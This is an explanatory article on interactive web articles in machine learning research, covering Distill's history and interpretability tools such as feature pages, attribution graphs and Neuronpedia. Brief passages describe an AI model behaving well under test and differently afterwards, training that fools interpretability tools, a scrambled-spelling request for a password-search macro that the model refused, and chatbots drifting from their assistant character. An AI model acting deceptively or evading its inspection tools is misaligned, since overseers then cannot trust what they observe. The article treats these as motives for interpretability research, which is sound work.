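# Interactive Articles as a Medium for Alignment and Interpretability Research

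## What is an interactive article?

An interactive article is a text on the web with figures that respond to the reader and form part of the explanation. The reader drags a slider, types in a number or clicks on a data point, and the result appears next to the sentence that discusses it. Newspapers use the form for climate data and elections, teachers use it for mathematics and physics, and a fairly small group of researchers uses it for work on artificial intelligence. In machine learning, the best-known examples come from *Distill*, an online journal that ran from 2016 to 2021. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, still publishes interactive articles about how neural networks work internally.

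Interpretability researchers have a practical reason to use interactive articles. A neural network has far more parts than anyone could print, and a reader who doubts a claim about one of them may want to see examples that the authors did not pick. The same might hold for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims that their developers and users intend. But interactive figures take a lot of work to build, and it isn't clear that readers get enough out of them to justify it.

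Figures in an interactive article must respond to the reader, which excludes static articles, meaning PDFs and ordinary blog posts with fixed pictures. It also excludes most video. *Authoring and Publishing Interactive Articles* (Conlen, 2021) makes this point about 3Blue1Brown's narrated mathematics animations on YouTube, which people praise for their clarity but can only watch. The boundary is slightly blurry, because in a series called "Visualizing Quaternions" the viewer can turn the animation while the narrator keeps talking.

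The figures in an interactive article must respond to the reader and also be part of an explanation. A dashboard has plenty of controls, but its users arrive with their own questions, and no author leads them through an argument. A computational notebook, such as Jupyter, is closer to an interactive article because it mixes prose with running code. Conlen distinguishes the two mainly by purpose. Programmers and data scientists use a notebook to work through a list of code cells and their outputs, whereas readers of an interactive article want only the graphics that the code produces.

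Interactive articles can also use controls other than sliders. *Explorable Proofs* (2026) describes a system that links a written mathematical proof to a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Readers can see a step worked out on a concrete example or trace which other steps it depends on.

### Origins

The idea is older than the web. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), a report for the US Air Force's research office, proposed using computers to help people understand and solve complex problems. It describes an imaginary architect who designs a building on a screen with the help of a computer "clerk", which calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The finished design and the reasoning behind it are stored on a tape. The client can load the tape, explore whatever details seem interesting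 and attach notes, much as a reader of an interactive article would.

In the 1970s Alan Kay's group at Xerox designed the Dynabook, a notebook-sized personal computer with simulation as its central use. They tested an early version with children, some of whom wrote their own drawing programs on it. By 2009 Kay's team was using the term "active essay" for a text built around simulation. Red Blob Games, a programming tutorial site, quotes their definition, in which a single narrative combines a written essay, program fragments and the live simulations they produce.

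The most influential statement came two years later, in *Explorable Explanations* by the interface designer Bret Victor (2011). Victor complains that readers of ordinary text have no easy way to check whether a conclusion would hold under a different assumption, so they end up trusting or distrusting the author blindly. His first interactive example is a Californian ballot measure to add $18 to the yearly car registration bill and spend the money on state parks. The reader can drag the $18 up or down, or change the admission charge, and the next paragraph updates to show the parks' new budget and number of visitors. Its wording also changes depending on whether the money would be enough to keep the parks open.

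A second example takes a textbook page about a digital audio filter and makes its two parameters adjustable. By changing them, the reader finds that some settings make the filter unstable, a fact missing from the textbook. The reader also sees that the textbook's formula for the cutoff frequency is only an approximation, because the line marking the nominal frequency misses the actual peak of the curve.

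Victor did not count a spreadsheet or a widget on its own as an interactive article. A spreadsheet may contain the same model of the parks' finances, but nobody can read it as an explanation. A widget on its own leaves its users to work things out alone. Victor thought that the author has to guide them, and that the text should also make sense to a reader who never uses the interactive parts.

The phrase "explorable explanation", which Peter Brusilovsky had used in passing in 1994, caught on after Victor's essay. In a postscript of February 2024, Victor complains that people now apply it to "any article with interactive pictures", and that nearly all of these articles teach. Victor had meant an argument intended to convince, backed by models that readers can open, edit and use to rebut the author. The narrower meaning is worth keeping. An explorable explanation, or explorable, is an interactive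 article built around a working model whose assumptions the reader can change. A page that only lets readers browse stored results is interactive but not explorable, because they can't use it to find out what would happen under different assumptions.

### Five uses

In a 2020 *Distill* article, which Conlen's thesis reprints, Fred Hohman, Conlen and Polo Chau surveyed sixty interactive articles and identified five things the form can do.

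One use of interactive articles is to connect people with data. A *New York Times* piece on race and income follows 10,000 men who grew up in rich families. Each moving dot in its chart stands for one man, which reminds readers that the statistics are about people. A video could do this too, but the survey counts animation among the techniques of interactive articles. Another use is to make systems playful, usually with sliders. In a simulation of flocking birds, for example, readers change the number of birds and other parameters to look for settings that produce something interesting.

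Interactive figures can also prompt self-reflection. In the *New York Times*'s "You Draw It" charts, readers draw how they think a trend continues before seeing the real data. *Crossing the Chasm* (Snyder, Stone and Heer, 2026) similarly describes using a slider as a cycle in which the reader makes an unspoken prediction, tests it and revises it. It does not settle which readers this helps, or in which subjects.

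The fourth use is personalised reading. For example, readers of an article about global warming enter their birthplace and year of birth to see how the climate there has changed since they were born.

The last is reducing cognitive load, mostly through details on demand. For example, a page can show an equation and explain a symbol when the reader asks. Hohman, Conlen and Chau took this further with a slider that shows a theorem about neural networks in increasing levels of detail, but this requires someone to write several versions of the theorem.

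The list is based on what designers do, so it is better evidence of what they intend than of what readers learn. Finding out what readers learn takes experiments. For research on AI, the playable system and details on demand probably matter most, and few readers need the content tailored to them personally.

### A worked example

Momentum, a common addition to the method by which people train neural networks, makes a good test of what a slider adds. Suppose that the error to be reduced depends on a single number w, as ½λw². This is a bowl with its lowest point at w = 0, and λ, the curvature, measures how steeply the sides rise. The slope at any point is λw. Gradient descent repeatedly moves w downhill by the slope times a step size α. Momentum adds a memory z of past slopes, of which a fraction β survives each step:

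z ← βz + λw

w ← w − αz

Goh (2017), in *Why Momentum Really Works*, an article in *Distill*, gives readers sliders for α and β and also derives the exact condition for w to settle at the bottom. For 0 ≤ β < 1 it is

0 < αλ < 2 + 2β.

When λ = 1 and there is no momentum (β = 0), each step multiplies w by 1 − α. At α = 1.9 the multiplier is −0.9, so w jumps to the other side of the bowl at each step but lands a bit closer to the bottom. After 50 steps, about half a percent of the original distance remains. At α = 2.1 the multiplier is −1.1, and after 50 steps w is 117 times as far from the bottom as when it started. Raising β to 0.9 raises the limit on α from 2 to 3.8, so w converges at α = 2.1.

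A reader with two sliders could find the change from 1.9 to 2.1 in a few seconds, and would probably notice some other things on the way. Starting from w = 1 and z = 0, with α = 2.1 and β = 0.9, the next five values of w are about −1.10, −0.68, 1.13, 0.39 and −1.09. That hardly looks like convergence, and it takes a few dozen steps before the swings have clearly died down. Moving α from 1.9 to 3 changes the rhythm of the swings but not how fast they fade. Over almost the whole permitted range, from about 0.003 to just under 3.8, they shrink on average by the same factor per step, √β, or about 0.949. (A footnote in Goh's article has 2√β, having lost a factor of one half. At β = 0.9 that would be about 1.9 and w would explode, so anyone who runs the two lines above can see that something is off.)

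Surprisingly, momentum slows convergence here. At α = 1.9, the distance is multiplied by 0.9 at each step without momentum and by 0.949 with it, and at α = 1 plain gradient descent reaches the bottom in a single step. People use momentum because real problems have many directions with different curvatures, and one step size has to serve them all. One of Goh's figures combines three directions, with λ = 0.01, 0.1 and 1. With the best possible settings, the long-run factor per step is 99/101 (about 0.98) for plain gradient descent and 9/11 (about 0.82) with momentum. By those factors alone, cutting the error to a hundredth takes about 230 steps without momentum and 23 with it.

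Much of this doesn't need a slider. The inequality covers every case, including those a reader would never try, and anyone comfortable with it can check α = 2.1 faster than they could drag a slider. A fixed picture also works well. The rate of convergence depends only on β and the product αλ, so a flat map of the two, coloured by rate, covers every setting, and Goh includes such a plot. The inequality doesn't show the path that w takes, such as the unpromising first five steps. An author could print that too, but would first have to guess that readers would want it. The sliders seem most useful to people who don't yet know what to ask.

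### Neural networks, features and circuits

A neural network is trained by much the same procedure, but with billions of numbers, called weights, in place of the single number w. A *neuron* is a small unit that takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The result for a given input is the neuron's *activation*. Neurons are arranged in *layers*, and each layer works on the output of earlier ones. A language model takes in text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a probability for every token that might come next.

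Developers don't choose a model's weights by hand, so they can end up with a model that works well without knowing how it works. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model and how that produces its outputs. It appeals to alignment researchers partly because behaviour can mislead. A model may reach the right answer for a bad reason, or behave well during a test and differently afterwards. Looking inside the model might let researchers distinguish these cases from those in which nothing is wrong. Plenty of alignment research doesn't involve looking inside models, such as designing training methods, testing how models behave and arguing about what future systems might do.

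The two most common terms in interpretability are feature and circuit. A *feature* is a pattern in a model's internal activity that researchers interpret as representing something, such as a curve in an image or a city in a text. The pattern is sometimes the activation of one neuron, but more often it spreads over many neurons, each of which also takes part in other features, so studying neurons one at a time reveals little. A *circuit* is a set of connected features that carry out a recognisable computation. In a model that classifies images, features for short curves at different angles might feed into a feature for circles.

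The words "read as" are in that definition because a feature's label is an interpretation, which can be wrong. Researchers typically name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly and deciding what these have in common. A feature that seems to stand for Paris might respond to capital cities in general, or to anything French. An interactive figure can show readers thousands of examples, including weaker activations where the label may no longer fit, whereas a printed page has room for perhaps a dozen, which the authors choose.

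## What did Distill publish, and how did it work?

*Distill* published 41 articles and two editorials between September 2016 and September 2021. Its founding editors, Chris Olah and Shan Carter, worked at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. They put four articles online in late 2016 and launched the journal publicly on 20 March 2017, with support from OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research, the research arm of the start-up investor Y Combinator.

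On the day of the launch, Olah (2017) announced on his personal blog that he would now publish his articles on deep learning in *Distill*. The blog's articles had drawn more than two million reads, and some university courses used them. But Olah had begun to worry that explaining other people's discoveries didn't count as research, and the idea of research debt was his answer.

### Research debt and academic credit

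Research debt is the work of understanding that researchers leave to every new reader when they publish results without explaining them clearly. In *Research Debt*, an essay dated two days after the launch, Olah and Carter (2017) argue for clear explanation by counting the time it saves. If an author spends *a* hours explaining an idea, and each of N readers spends *b* hours understanding it, the total is a + bN hours. An average post on Olah's blog had over 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second saves about 28 hours. The same formula may also explain why a growing field fragments, since everyone has more colleagues' work to understand, and at some point people give up and specialise.

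The time spent on an interactive article is much harder to justify when the paper has few readers. *Distill* warned on its submission page that an article often took more than 100 hours. To save 100 hours between them, 100,000 readers need to save only four seconds each, but 20 readers need to save five hours each. Olah and Carter would probably reply that explaining an idea also improves it. In an editorial on its first year, *Distill* (2018) gives the example of Gabriel Goh, who found gaps in his own understanding while building the figures for the article on momentum.

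Few researchers did this work. In Olah and Carter's experience, plenty wanted to write explanations but had no career path for it, because colleagues didn't regard it as a real contribution. Olah and Carter thought the cynical explanation, that people want their work to look difficult, was a minor factor.

Carter and Olah (2017), in *Distill: Supporting Clarity in Machine Learning*, pointed out that traditional venues couldn't host interactive figures, so people who made them got no academic credit. *Distill* was meant to fix this by giving a web page the standing of a paper, with peer review, a Google Scholar listing and a DOI, the permanent identifier that journals use for citations. In *Distill: An Interactive, Visual Journal for Machine Learning Research*, steering committee member Michael Nielsen (2017) also hoped for "users" who would change the models inside an article and perhaps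 one day do original research there. By 2021 the editors no longer believed that a journal could change how institutions assigned credit.

Alongside the journal, the Distill Prize offered $10,000 for clear work on machine learning, wherever it was published. The prize's page lists an endowment of $125,000 from Olah, Greg Brockman, Jeff Dean, DeepMind and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker. In *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning*, Open Philanthropy filed its $25,000 share under risks from advanced AI. It hoped to encourage a culture of understanding how these systems work, and to meet researchers who could think and write clearly about the risks. Improving interpretability was a minor consideration. By August 2018 the prize had attracted 59 submissions, including entire lecture series, and the organisers had not yet picked a winner.

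### From draft to publication

To submit an article, which could be any length, an author put its files in a GitHub repository and emailed the editors. An editor decided within about one to four weeks whether the submission was a fit, and outside review then took roughly one to three months. Reviewers asked whether the article advanced the research community's discussion, whether it communicated outstandingly well, and whether it had scientific integrity. Integrity required accurate results, a general description that matched them, and openness about weaknesses.

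When *Distill* published an article, it made the article's repository public, including the reviews. Readers could then report problems there, and if the author ignored a serious one, the editors could display it in the article's margin.

Editors also helped authors with diagrams and prose, since few researchers can design figures. *Distill* (2021) estimates that this help took more than 50 hours per article for some early articles. The journal dropped this mentoring as a formal policy in 2018 because the volunteer editors could not keep up.

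Authors had a free, open-source template for layout. According to *Distill*'s guide for authors, one line of code was enough to give a web page the journal's look, and special tags handled citations and footnotes. Authors still had to program the interactive figures themselves, and the guide recommended a graphics library called D3 for this.

In 2020 the journal added *threads*, a format meant for early-stage work. Each thread collected short articles on a narrow topic, with comments from experts in neighbouring fields and an open chat channel. The journal ran two, one on circuits and one on self-organising systems, such as simulated cells that grow into a pattern by following local rules.

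### The output in numbers

*Distill*'s archive lists 32 entries: 28 stand-alone pieces, the two threads and two editorials. The threads contain another 13 articles. The archive page gives no dates or types, so the years below come from ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, on its *Distill 2016* page and those for later years. The types are a judgement based on titles and descriptions, and a few articles could go in a different column.

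| Year | Explanations and reviews | New research | Essays and discussions | Thread articles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2017 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 2018 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2019 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| 2020 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 11 |
| 2021 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 10 |

If the threads are counted, more than half of *Distill*'s articles were new research, and at least 17 of the 41 were about what happens inside trained networks. *Distilling Research at Scale* (Oderinwale, 2025) describes the journal's goal as clarifying existing findings rather than introducing new ones, which fits the founding essay better than the articles in the table. The growth after 2019 came from the threads, since the number of stand-alone pieces fell from eight to five and then three.

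### How to misread a map

*How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) is one of the earliest articles and one of the clearest cases for interactive figures. t-SNE draws data with hundreds of dimensions as a flat map, on which similar points should land close together. The article lets readers run t-SNE in the browser on artificial data whose true shape they already know. They can change the *perplexity*, roughly a guess at how many close neighbours each point has, and watch the map form.

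Readers mostly learn what not to infer from a t-SNE plot. t-SNE expands dense clusters and contracts sparse ones, so it draws two clusters at about the same size even if one is ten times as spread out as the other. Distances between clusters are also unreliable. With three clusters of 50 points each, a perplexity of 50 correctly showed that one pair was much further apart than another, but with 200 points in each cluster, none of the settings tried gave a good result. At a perplexity of 2, 500 points of pure noise formed clumps that could be mistaken for real clusters.

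The article needed one correction before the journal's launch. Laurens van der Maaten, who had introduced t-SNE with Geoffrey Hinton, pointed out problems when the perplexity is larger than the number of points, and the authors added an explanation. Later, Melville reworked the three-cluster example and got a good map of the larger clusters by raising the perplexity beyond 100, to the size of a cluster. The warning still holds, because someone with real data wouldn't know the cluster sizes beforehand.

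### Looking inside image networks

*Distill*'s best-known research is about networks that classify photographs. Google researchers began making pictures from such networks in 2015. According to Google's 2018 blog post *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, the first results were psychedelic enough to start a small art movement called DeepDream.

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) used the technique of the same name to study what individual parts of a network respond to. The technique starts with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make a chosen neuron more active. The image may eventually show something like a dog's snout. Without constraints, this tends to produce noisy images, so researchers restrict how the image can change, for example by shifting or rotating it slightly between steps. The article's main claim was that remarkably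 simple methods gave pictures as good as any, and that standard optimisation techniques could solve many of the remaining problems. According to Google's *Feature Visualization* announcement, readers could try out the techniques or combine pairs of neurons and see the hybrid image. An appendix showed the pictures for every channel of the network (a channel is one detector that the network applies across the whole image).

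A picture of what activates a neuron doesn't explain a network's decision, though. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan, Johnson and colleagues (2018) combined these pictures with *attribution*, which estimates how much one part of a network contributes to another part or to the output. They estimated this by multiplying a neuron's activation by the rate at which the output rises with it. In one figure, hovering over a detector, such as one for floppy ears, shows where in a photograph of a Labrador it was active and which classifications it supported. Clicking on the detector shows which earlier detectors contributed most to it and which later ones it supported most. Readers could also use the accompanying notebooks to apply the methods to other models.

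The article has a section on whether these figures can be trusted. Some neurons respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars, so a single picture may mislead. Other researchers had found many attribution methods unreliable, and the article defends its own mainly for neighbouring layers, where the relationship is close to linear. It also warns that training a model to look right in an interpretability tool might make the tool's output misleading, which is still a problem for using interpretability in alignment.

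Both articles show a few neurons or one photograph at a time. Google's *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong, Schubert and colleagues, 2019) tried to show a whole layer. The researchers ran a million images through the network and recorded the activations at one random position in each. They used UMAP, a method similar to t-SNE, to place these activations on a flat map. They then divided the map into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell and generated a picture of the average.

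Readers can move around the map and find regions for buildings, food, animal ears or watery backgrounds. Each cell is labelled with the classification it most supports. The map is a good way to discover what a layer represents without deciding in advance what to look for. But each cell shows an average, which can hide differences between the activations in it, and distances on the map may be misleading for the reasons given in the t-SNE article.

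### The Circuits thread

Distill's most ambitious project was the Circuits thread, which began in March 2020. It was an attempt to understand one image network, InceptionV1, neuron by neuron, though the network has about 10,000 of them. The opening essay, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), made three claims, as summarized by ML Anthology: networks contain meaningful features, interpretable circuits connect these features, and similar features and circuits appear in different models.

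The newsletter *Dynamically Typed*, in *Distill: Zoom in on Circuits*, said the Distill paper gave substantive evidence for its claims about features and circuits, such as neurons that detect curves and neurons that recognise a dog's head whichever way it faces. The newsletter named no such evidence for the paper's claim about different models.

Eight further articles followed. One sorted the neurons in the first five layers into groups, and readers could click on a neuron to look up its weights. The strongest evidence came from *Curve Circuits* (2021), which worked out how the network detects curves and then used the same ideas to build a small artificial version from scratch. That is a harder test than giving neurons plausible names, because a wrong explanation would be unlikely to produce a working detector.

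Researchers have since moved on from image classifiers to language models, and mostly from single neurons to features spread over many neurons. They made the second change because, as *Zoom In* had already described, some neurons responded to both cars and dogs. Later experiments tested how much people learn about a neuron from the generated pictures. The main part of the work to survive is the search for features and the connections between them, which Olah continued in the Transformer Circuits series.

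### The alignment essay

Only one article was directly about alignment. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argued that training AI to do what people want requires studying people. A system trained on human judgements can inherit human mistakes, and it is hard to predict how well people will judge arguments they only partly understand. Irving and Askell proposed running experiments before the technology was ready, with people playing the part of the AI. For example, two people could argue for opposite answers to a question while a third decides who is right.

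The essay is a weak precedent for interactive alignment research because its argument doesn't depend on any interactive figures. It does show that *Distill* would publish alignment work that might have been hard to place at a technical conference.

### Readers, citations and reuse

*Distill* published its most complete readership and citation figures in August 2018, when it had 12 papers. It had over a million unique readers, 2.9 million views, and an average of 23 citations per paper. That average would have put it in the top 2% of journals in a standard index, but the editors called the comparison somewhat unfair because a journal that publishes very little can more easily publish only papers with impact. The readership is impressive for academic papers, though not so different from the two million reads of Olah's blog.

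Over 6,000 readers had opened the notebooks by then, about 3% of those who viewed the articles that linked to them. That share seems low for a journal that hoped to turn readers into users, but 6,000 people trying out a paper's code is a lot by ordinary academic standards.

David Ha and his collaborators used Distill's template to publish their own interactive articles outside the journal, including one on "world models". The open licence let textbook writers copy Distill's figures. *Learned Features*, a chapter in an online book on interpretable machine learning, reprints one from *Feature Visualization* and refers readers to the original for more. Distill's vocabulary also reached alignment researchers. Raemon quotes *Research Debt* at length in *Distillation & Pedagogy*, a topic page on the Alignment Forum.

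### Was it Google's house journal?

Kent Anderson, a publishing executive, attacked *Distill* in *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018), a post on The Scholarly Kitchen, the academic publishing blog he had founded. By his count, 21 of 26 authors and all three editors worked for Google, which also owned the web address. Carter and Olah had called *Distill* an independent organisation, but Anderson could find no sign that it existed as a legal entity. He was tempted to dismiss the journal as a "corporate vanity journal".

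Anderson also suspected, without direct evidence, that Google was hiding its role to avoid the legal duties of a publisher. When a commenter pointed out that IBM and Bell Labs had also run house journals, he made the fairer point that those journals carried the company's name.

He wrote that 12 of the 26 authors were editors, but there were only three editors, so he must have been counting credits rather than people. According to the archive, the ten articles published by then had 28 credits, shared by 15 people. His criticism still holds, because Olah or Carter co-authored seven of the ten.

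Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, replied that The Scholarly Kitchen was largely an advocacy blog for publishing companies, and that Anderson was really bothered that people already took *Distill* seriously. He may be right, but that doesn't address the complaint about editors publishing their own work. The journal did bar editors from handling their own papers. For *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Justin Gilmer, who was not on the editorial team, served as acting editor, and the three reviewers' reports are public. Two months after Anderson's post, the editors acknowledged that conflicts of interest were common in such a small community and said they would recruit more editors.

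In 2021 the editors defended the practice more directly. They argued that few people wanted to make this kind of article, so it was natural that some of them were editors. They also said they had held back several of their own articles to avoid the appearance of corruption. The later record partly supports them. Outside the Circuits thread, Olah or Carter co-wrote only 5 of the 22 articles published after Anderson's post. But the journal never became much less dependent on its founders for interpretability work, and they contributed to 14 of its 17 articles on the insides of networks.

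## How do interpretability researchers use interactive figures today?

*Distill* published its last articles in September 2021. Three months later, Chris Olah and colleagues at Anthropic published the first paper of the Transformer Circuits Thread on their own website. The series applied the idea of *Distill*'s Circuits thread to transformers, the networks behind language models. Interactive figures have since become fairly common in interpretability research, though many now appear on Neuronpedia, a shared website, rather than in articles.

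### The Transformer Circuits Thread

Anthropic's interpretability team writes, edits and publishes the Thread, so no journal decides what to accept. The pages still look a lot like *Distill*'s, with authors, affiliations and a date at the top, plenty of side notes, and figures that respond to the mouse. Shan Carter, who founded *Distill* with Olah, co-wrote several of the main papers.

Those papers are very long. The team published two on 27 March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for following a model's computation on a single prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses that method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight model. Willison (2025), who blogs about programming and language models, was delighted that neither paper was a PDF.

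The team also posts short updates, some on minor points it never expects to turn into a paper. Anthropic's July *Circuits Updates* (2025), for example, include a review of interpretability research in biology and a note by Olah that restates some of the team's earliest work in terms of features. The team opens these updates by asking readers to judge them as they would a colleague's brief remarks at a lab meeting, rather than as a finished paper. *Distill*'s threads were also meant for early work, but they included comments from outside experts. Each update lists only its authors and an editor from the team.

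### Reading a feature page

The most common interactive figure on the Thread is the feature page, which shows what a single feature responds to. Language models also have neurons like the one in *Distill* that responded to both cats and cars. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, took apart a small language model in which one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite a layer's activations x as a sum of patterns:

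x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed pattern across the layer's 512 neurons, and each f measures how strongly that pattern is present at the current token. Training penalises the total size of the f's, which leaves most of them at zero. The patterns are the features, and the paper focuses on a run that produced 4,096 of them.

The paper's 4,096 features were too many to read as lists of numbers, so it came with a browser for looking up any of them. Readers could also see every feature active on each token of 25 texts, or explore a map that placed similar features near each other. The map was made with UMAP, like the activation atlases in *Distill*.

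A feature page in the 2025 papers first shows snippets of public text in which the feature was most active, with highlighting that shows its activation at each token. Other snippets show activations at steps from the maximum down towards zero, so the reader can check whether the feature's label also fits weaker activations. The page also lists the tokens that the feature most promotes or suppresses through its direct connections to the model's output.

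Neuronpedia has similar pages for many other models. One describes a feature in layer 5 of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. An OpenAI model labeled the feature as being about the word "browse" and its variations. According to Neuronpedia, the examples come from 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about three million tokens. The most suppressed tokens include fragments such as "utom" and "adol", which don't help explain the feature. That isn't surprising for an early layer, since Ameisen and colleagues found such lists more meaningful in later layers.

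Two features can look the same on their pages but have different effects. The May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives the example of asking a model for the colour of grass. Two of the active features have green-related examples and promote green-related tokens, but inhibiting one changes the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other does nothing. The researchers found the difference by looking at which later features each one connects to. The feature with no effect mostly feeds into features for colour codes in programming. When they asked for the code for green, inhibiting that feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

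The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five lookalike features and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to change the model's answer. A perfect ranking scores 0, and random guessing averages 0.5. Opus scored 0.457 with only the top examples. Adding the promoted tokens barely helped (0.446), but adding the later features as well improved the score to 0.355. The results suggest that the standard page should probably include a feature's connections, although these were hard cases, selected because the features looked alike.

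Feature pages also become impractical for long conversations. According to Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates*, even a short transcript can involve thousands to millions of feature activations. The team tried training features on the average of a whole turn. An AI judge preferred these to ordinary features for describing a turn in 77% of cases, but they were worse for telling one turn from nine others (74% correct, against 95% for ordinary features).

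### Following a prompt from Dallas to Austin

An attribution graph connects features to show which ones influenced which others, and the output, on one particular prompt. To make one, Ameisen and colleagues first train a *replacement model*, in which features take over the work of the original neurons. They then calculate the strength of the arrow from an earlier feature s to a later feature t:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

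Here a(s) is the activation of s on this prompt, and w(s→t) is how strongly s feeds into t. The arrows into t add up to the total input that determines whether t activates. The graph also has nodes for the tokens in the prompt, for possible outputs, and for errors, which are whatever the features did not reproduce.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the software removes the nodes and arrows that matter least to the output. Removing more makes the graph smaller but less complete. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, where 1 means that the displayed features account for all the input to the important nodes. The default setting left 55 nodes, with a score of 0.70.

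Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". They ask whether the model first works out that the state is Texas or has memorised the answer.

A reader can start from the "Austin" output and follow the strongest arrows back towards the prompt. Hovering over or clicking a node shows more information about the feature. Ctrl- or Cmd-clicking a node adds it to a smaller graph, where the reader can group related features into a *supernode*. In the acronym prompt, for instance, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter matters there, so it makes sense to group them.

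After this grouping, the Dallas graph has two main paths:

Dallas → Texas → say Austin

capital → say a capital → say Austin

The features labeled "Say Austin" make the model more likely to output "Austin". The two paths meet at these features, as expected if the model combines the state with the request for a capital. Lindsey and colleagues also found shortcut reasoning alongside the two steps, so the intermediate "Texas" is only part of how Haiku gets the answer.

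The researchers tested the graph by changing features in Haiku itself. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but had little effect on "Texas". They then replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found by changing Dallas to Oakland in the same prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". These results are much better evidence than the labels alone, especially since the researchers had chosen the labels and groups before measuring the effects.

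Readers of the paper can browse the graph and regroup its nodes, but the figure is not fully explorable because they can't repeat the experiment on Haiku, whose weights Anthropic doesn't release. They can check whether the "Texas" features seem to represent Texas, but they have to rely on the paper's reported results for the effect of replacing those features.

### What the graph leaves out

The Dallas graph is one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they acknowledge that their examples are a biased sample. A graph also describes the replacement model, which might reach the same output differently from the original model.

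The most serious gap in the 2025 papers concerns *attention*, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text. The graphs show the information that moves but don't explain why the model moved it. For example, Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph shows that Haiku answered "B" because of a feature that is active after "(b)", but not how Haiku picked out 1945. A few months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) described a way to add this explanation to the graphs.

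Sometimes a graph contains too many error nodes to explain what the model did. In one test, a user asked Haiku in scrambled spelling for a macro to search for passwords, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers couldn't trace what had set off the refusal. Graphs also show only active features by default, so they leave out features that matter because they were switched off, such as the "can't answer" features that the model suppresses when it recognises a name.

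Finally, each graph covers only one prompt. In a joint report on Neuronpedia, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations compare graphs to execution traces: a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. Working out the model's general method means comparing many graphs, which is slow. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites an estimate that an experienced person needs about two hours to analyse one prompt, which is longer than most casual readers will spend on a figure.

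### Neuronpedia

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia as a public reference and set of tools for studying neural networks. Its supporters include Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund and Anthropic. The site became open source in March 2025. By late 2026, it hosted over five terabytes of activations, explanations and other data, and readers could search more than 50 million features and similar items.

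Most of this comes from other people's research. Google DeepMind contributed features for its Gemma models, Alibaba for Qwen, and OpenAI for GPT-2. Fudan University, non-profits such as EleutherAI, and individual researchers have also contributed. The models range from GPT-2 Small, which is tiny by current standards, to DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Readers can quickly test a feature's label by typing in a sentence and seeing whether the feature activates. A feature that seems to stand for Paris, for instance, should not activate on sentences about Rome. Readers can also *steer* the model by making a feature stronger or weaker while the model writes, and see how the text changes.

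In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) released open-source software for making attribution graphs on models with public weights, and Neuronpedia provided the interface. A reader types in a prompt, waits for the graph, and groups its features into supernodes, as in Anthropic's papers. A later update to the interface let readers inhibit these groups to test their explanation, again with Dallas as the example. By about August 2025, readers had generated over 7,000 graphs. According to the joint report, what people find in these small models is often less exciting than the results from Haiku.

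Victor's explorable explanations combined a working model with an author's argument. Anthropic's papers in the Thread guide readers through an argument but show stored results instead of a working model, while Neuronpedia provides working models but leaves readers to decide what to do with them. Authors could combine the two by embedding Neuronpedia's feature pages in their own articles, which Neuronpedia supports. A feature page inside a paragraph about that feature would be close to what Victor had in mind.

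In January 2026, Neuronpedia and Anthropic launched a demonstration of how a chatbot can drift away from its usual assistant character. In June, Neuronpedia added a browser for more than 36,000 *attention heads*, the components that carry out attention, from 37 models. It announced a project with the MIT Media Lab in the latest post on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, dated 15 October 2026.

Groups outside Anthropic have also worked on the gaps in its method. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University developed graphs that include attention. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced that Neuronpedia readers could generate these graphs for a small Qwen model. Triangular nodes represent attention, and clicking on one shows which pairs of features caused the model to attend from one position to another.

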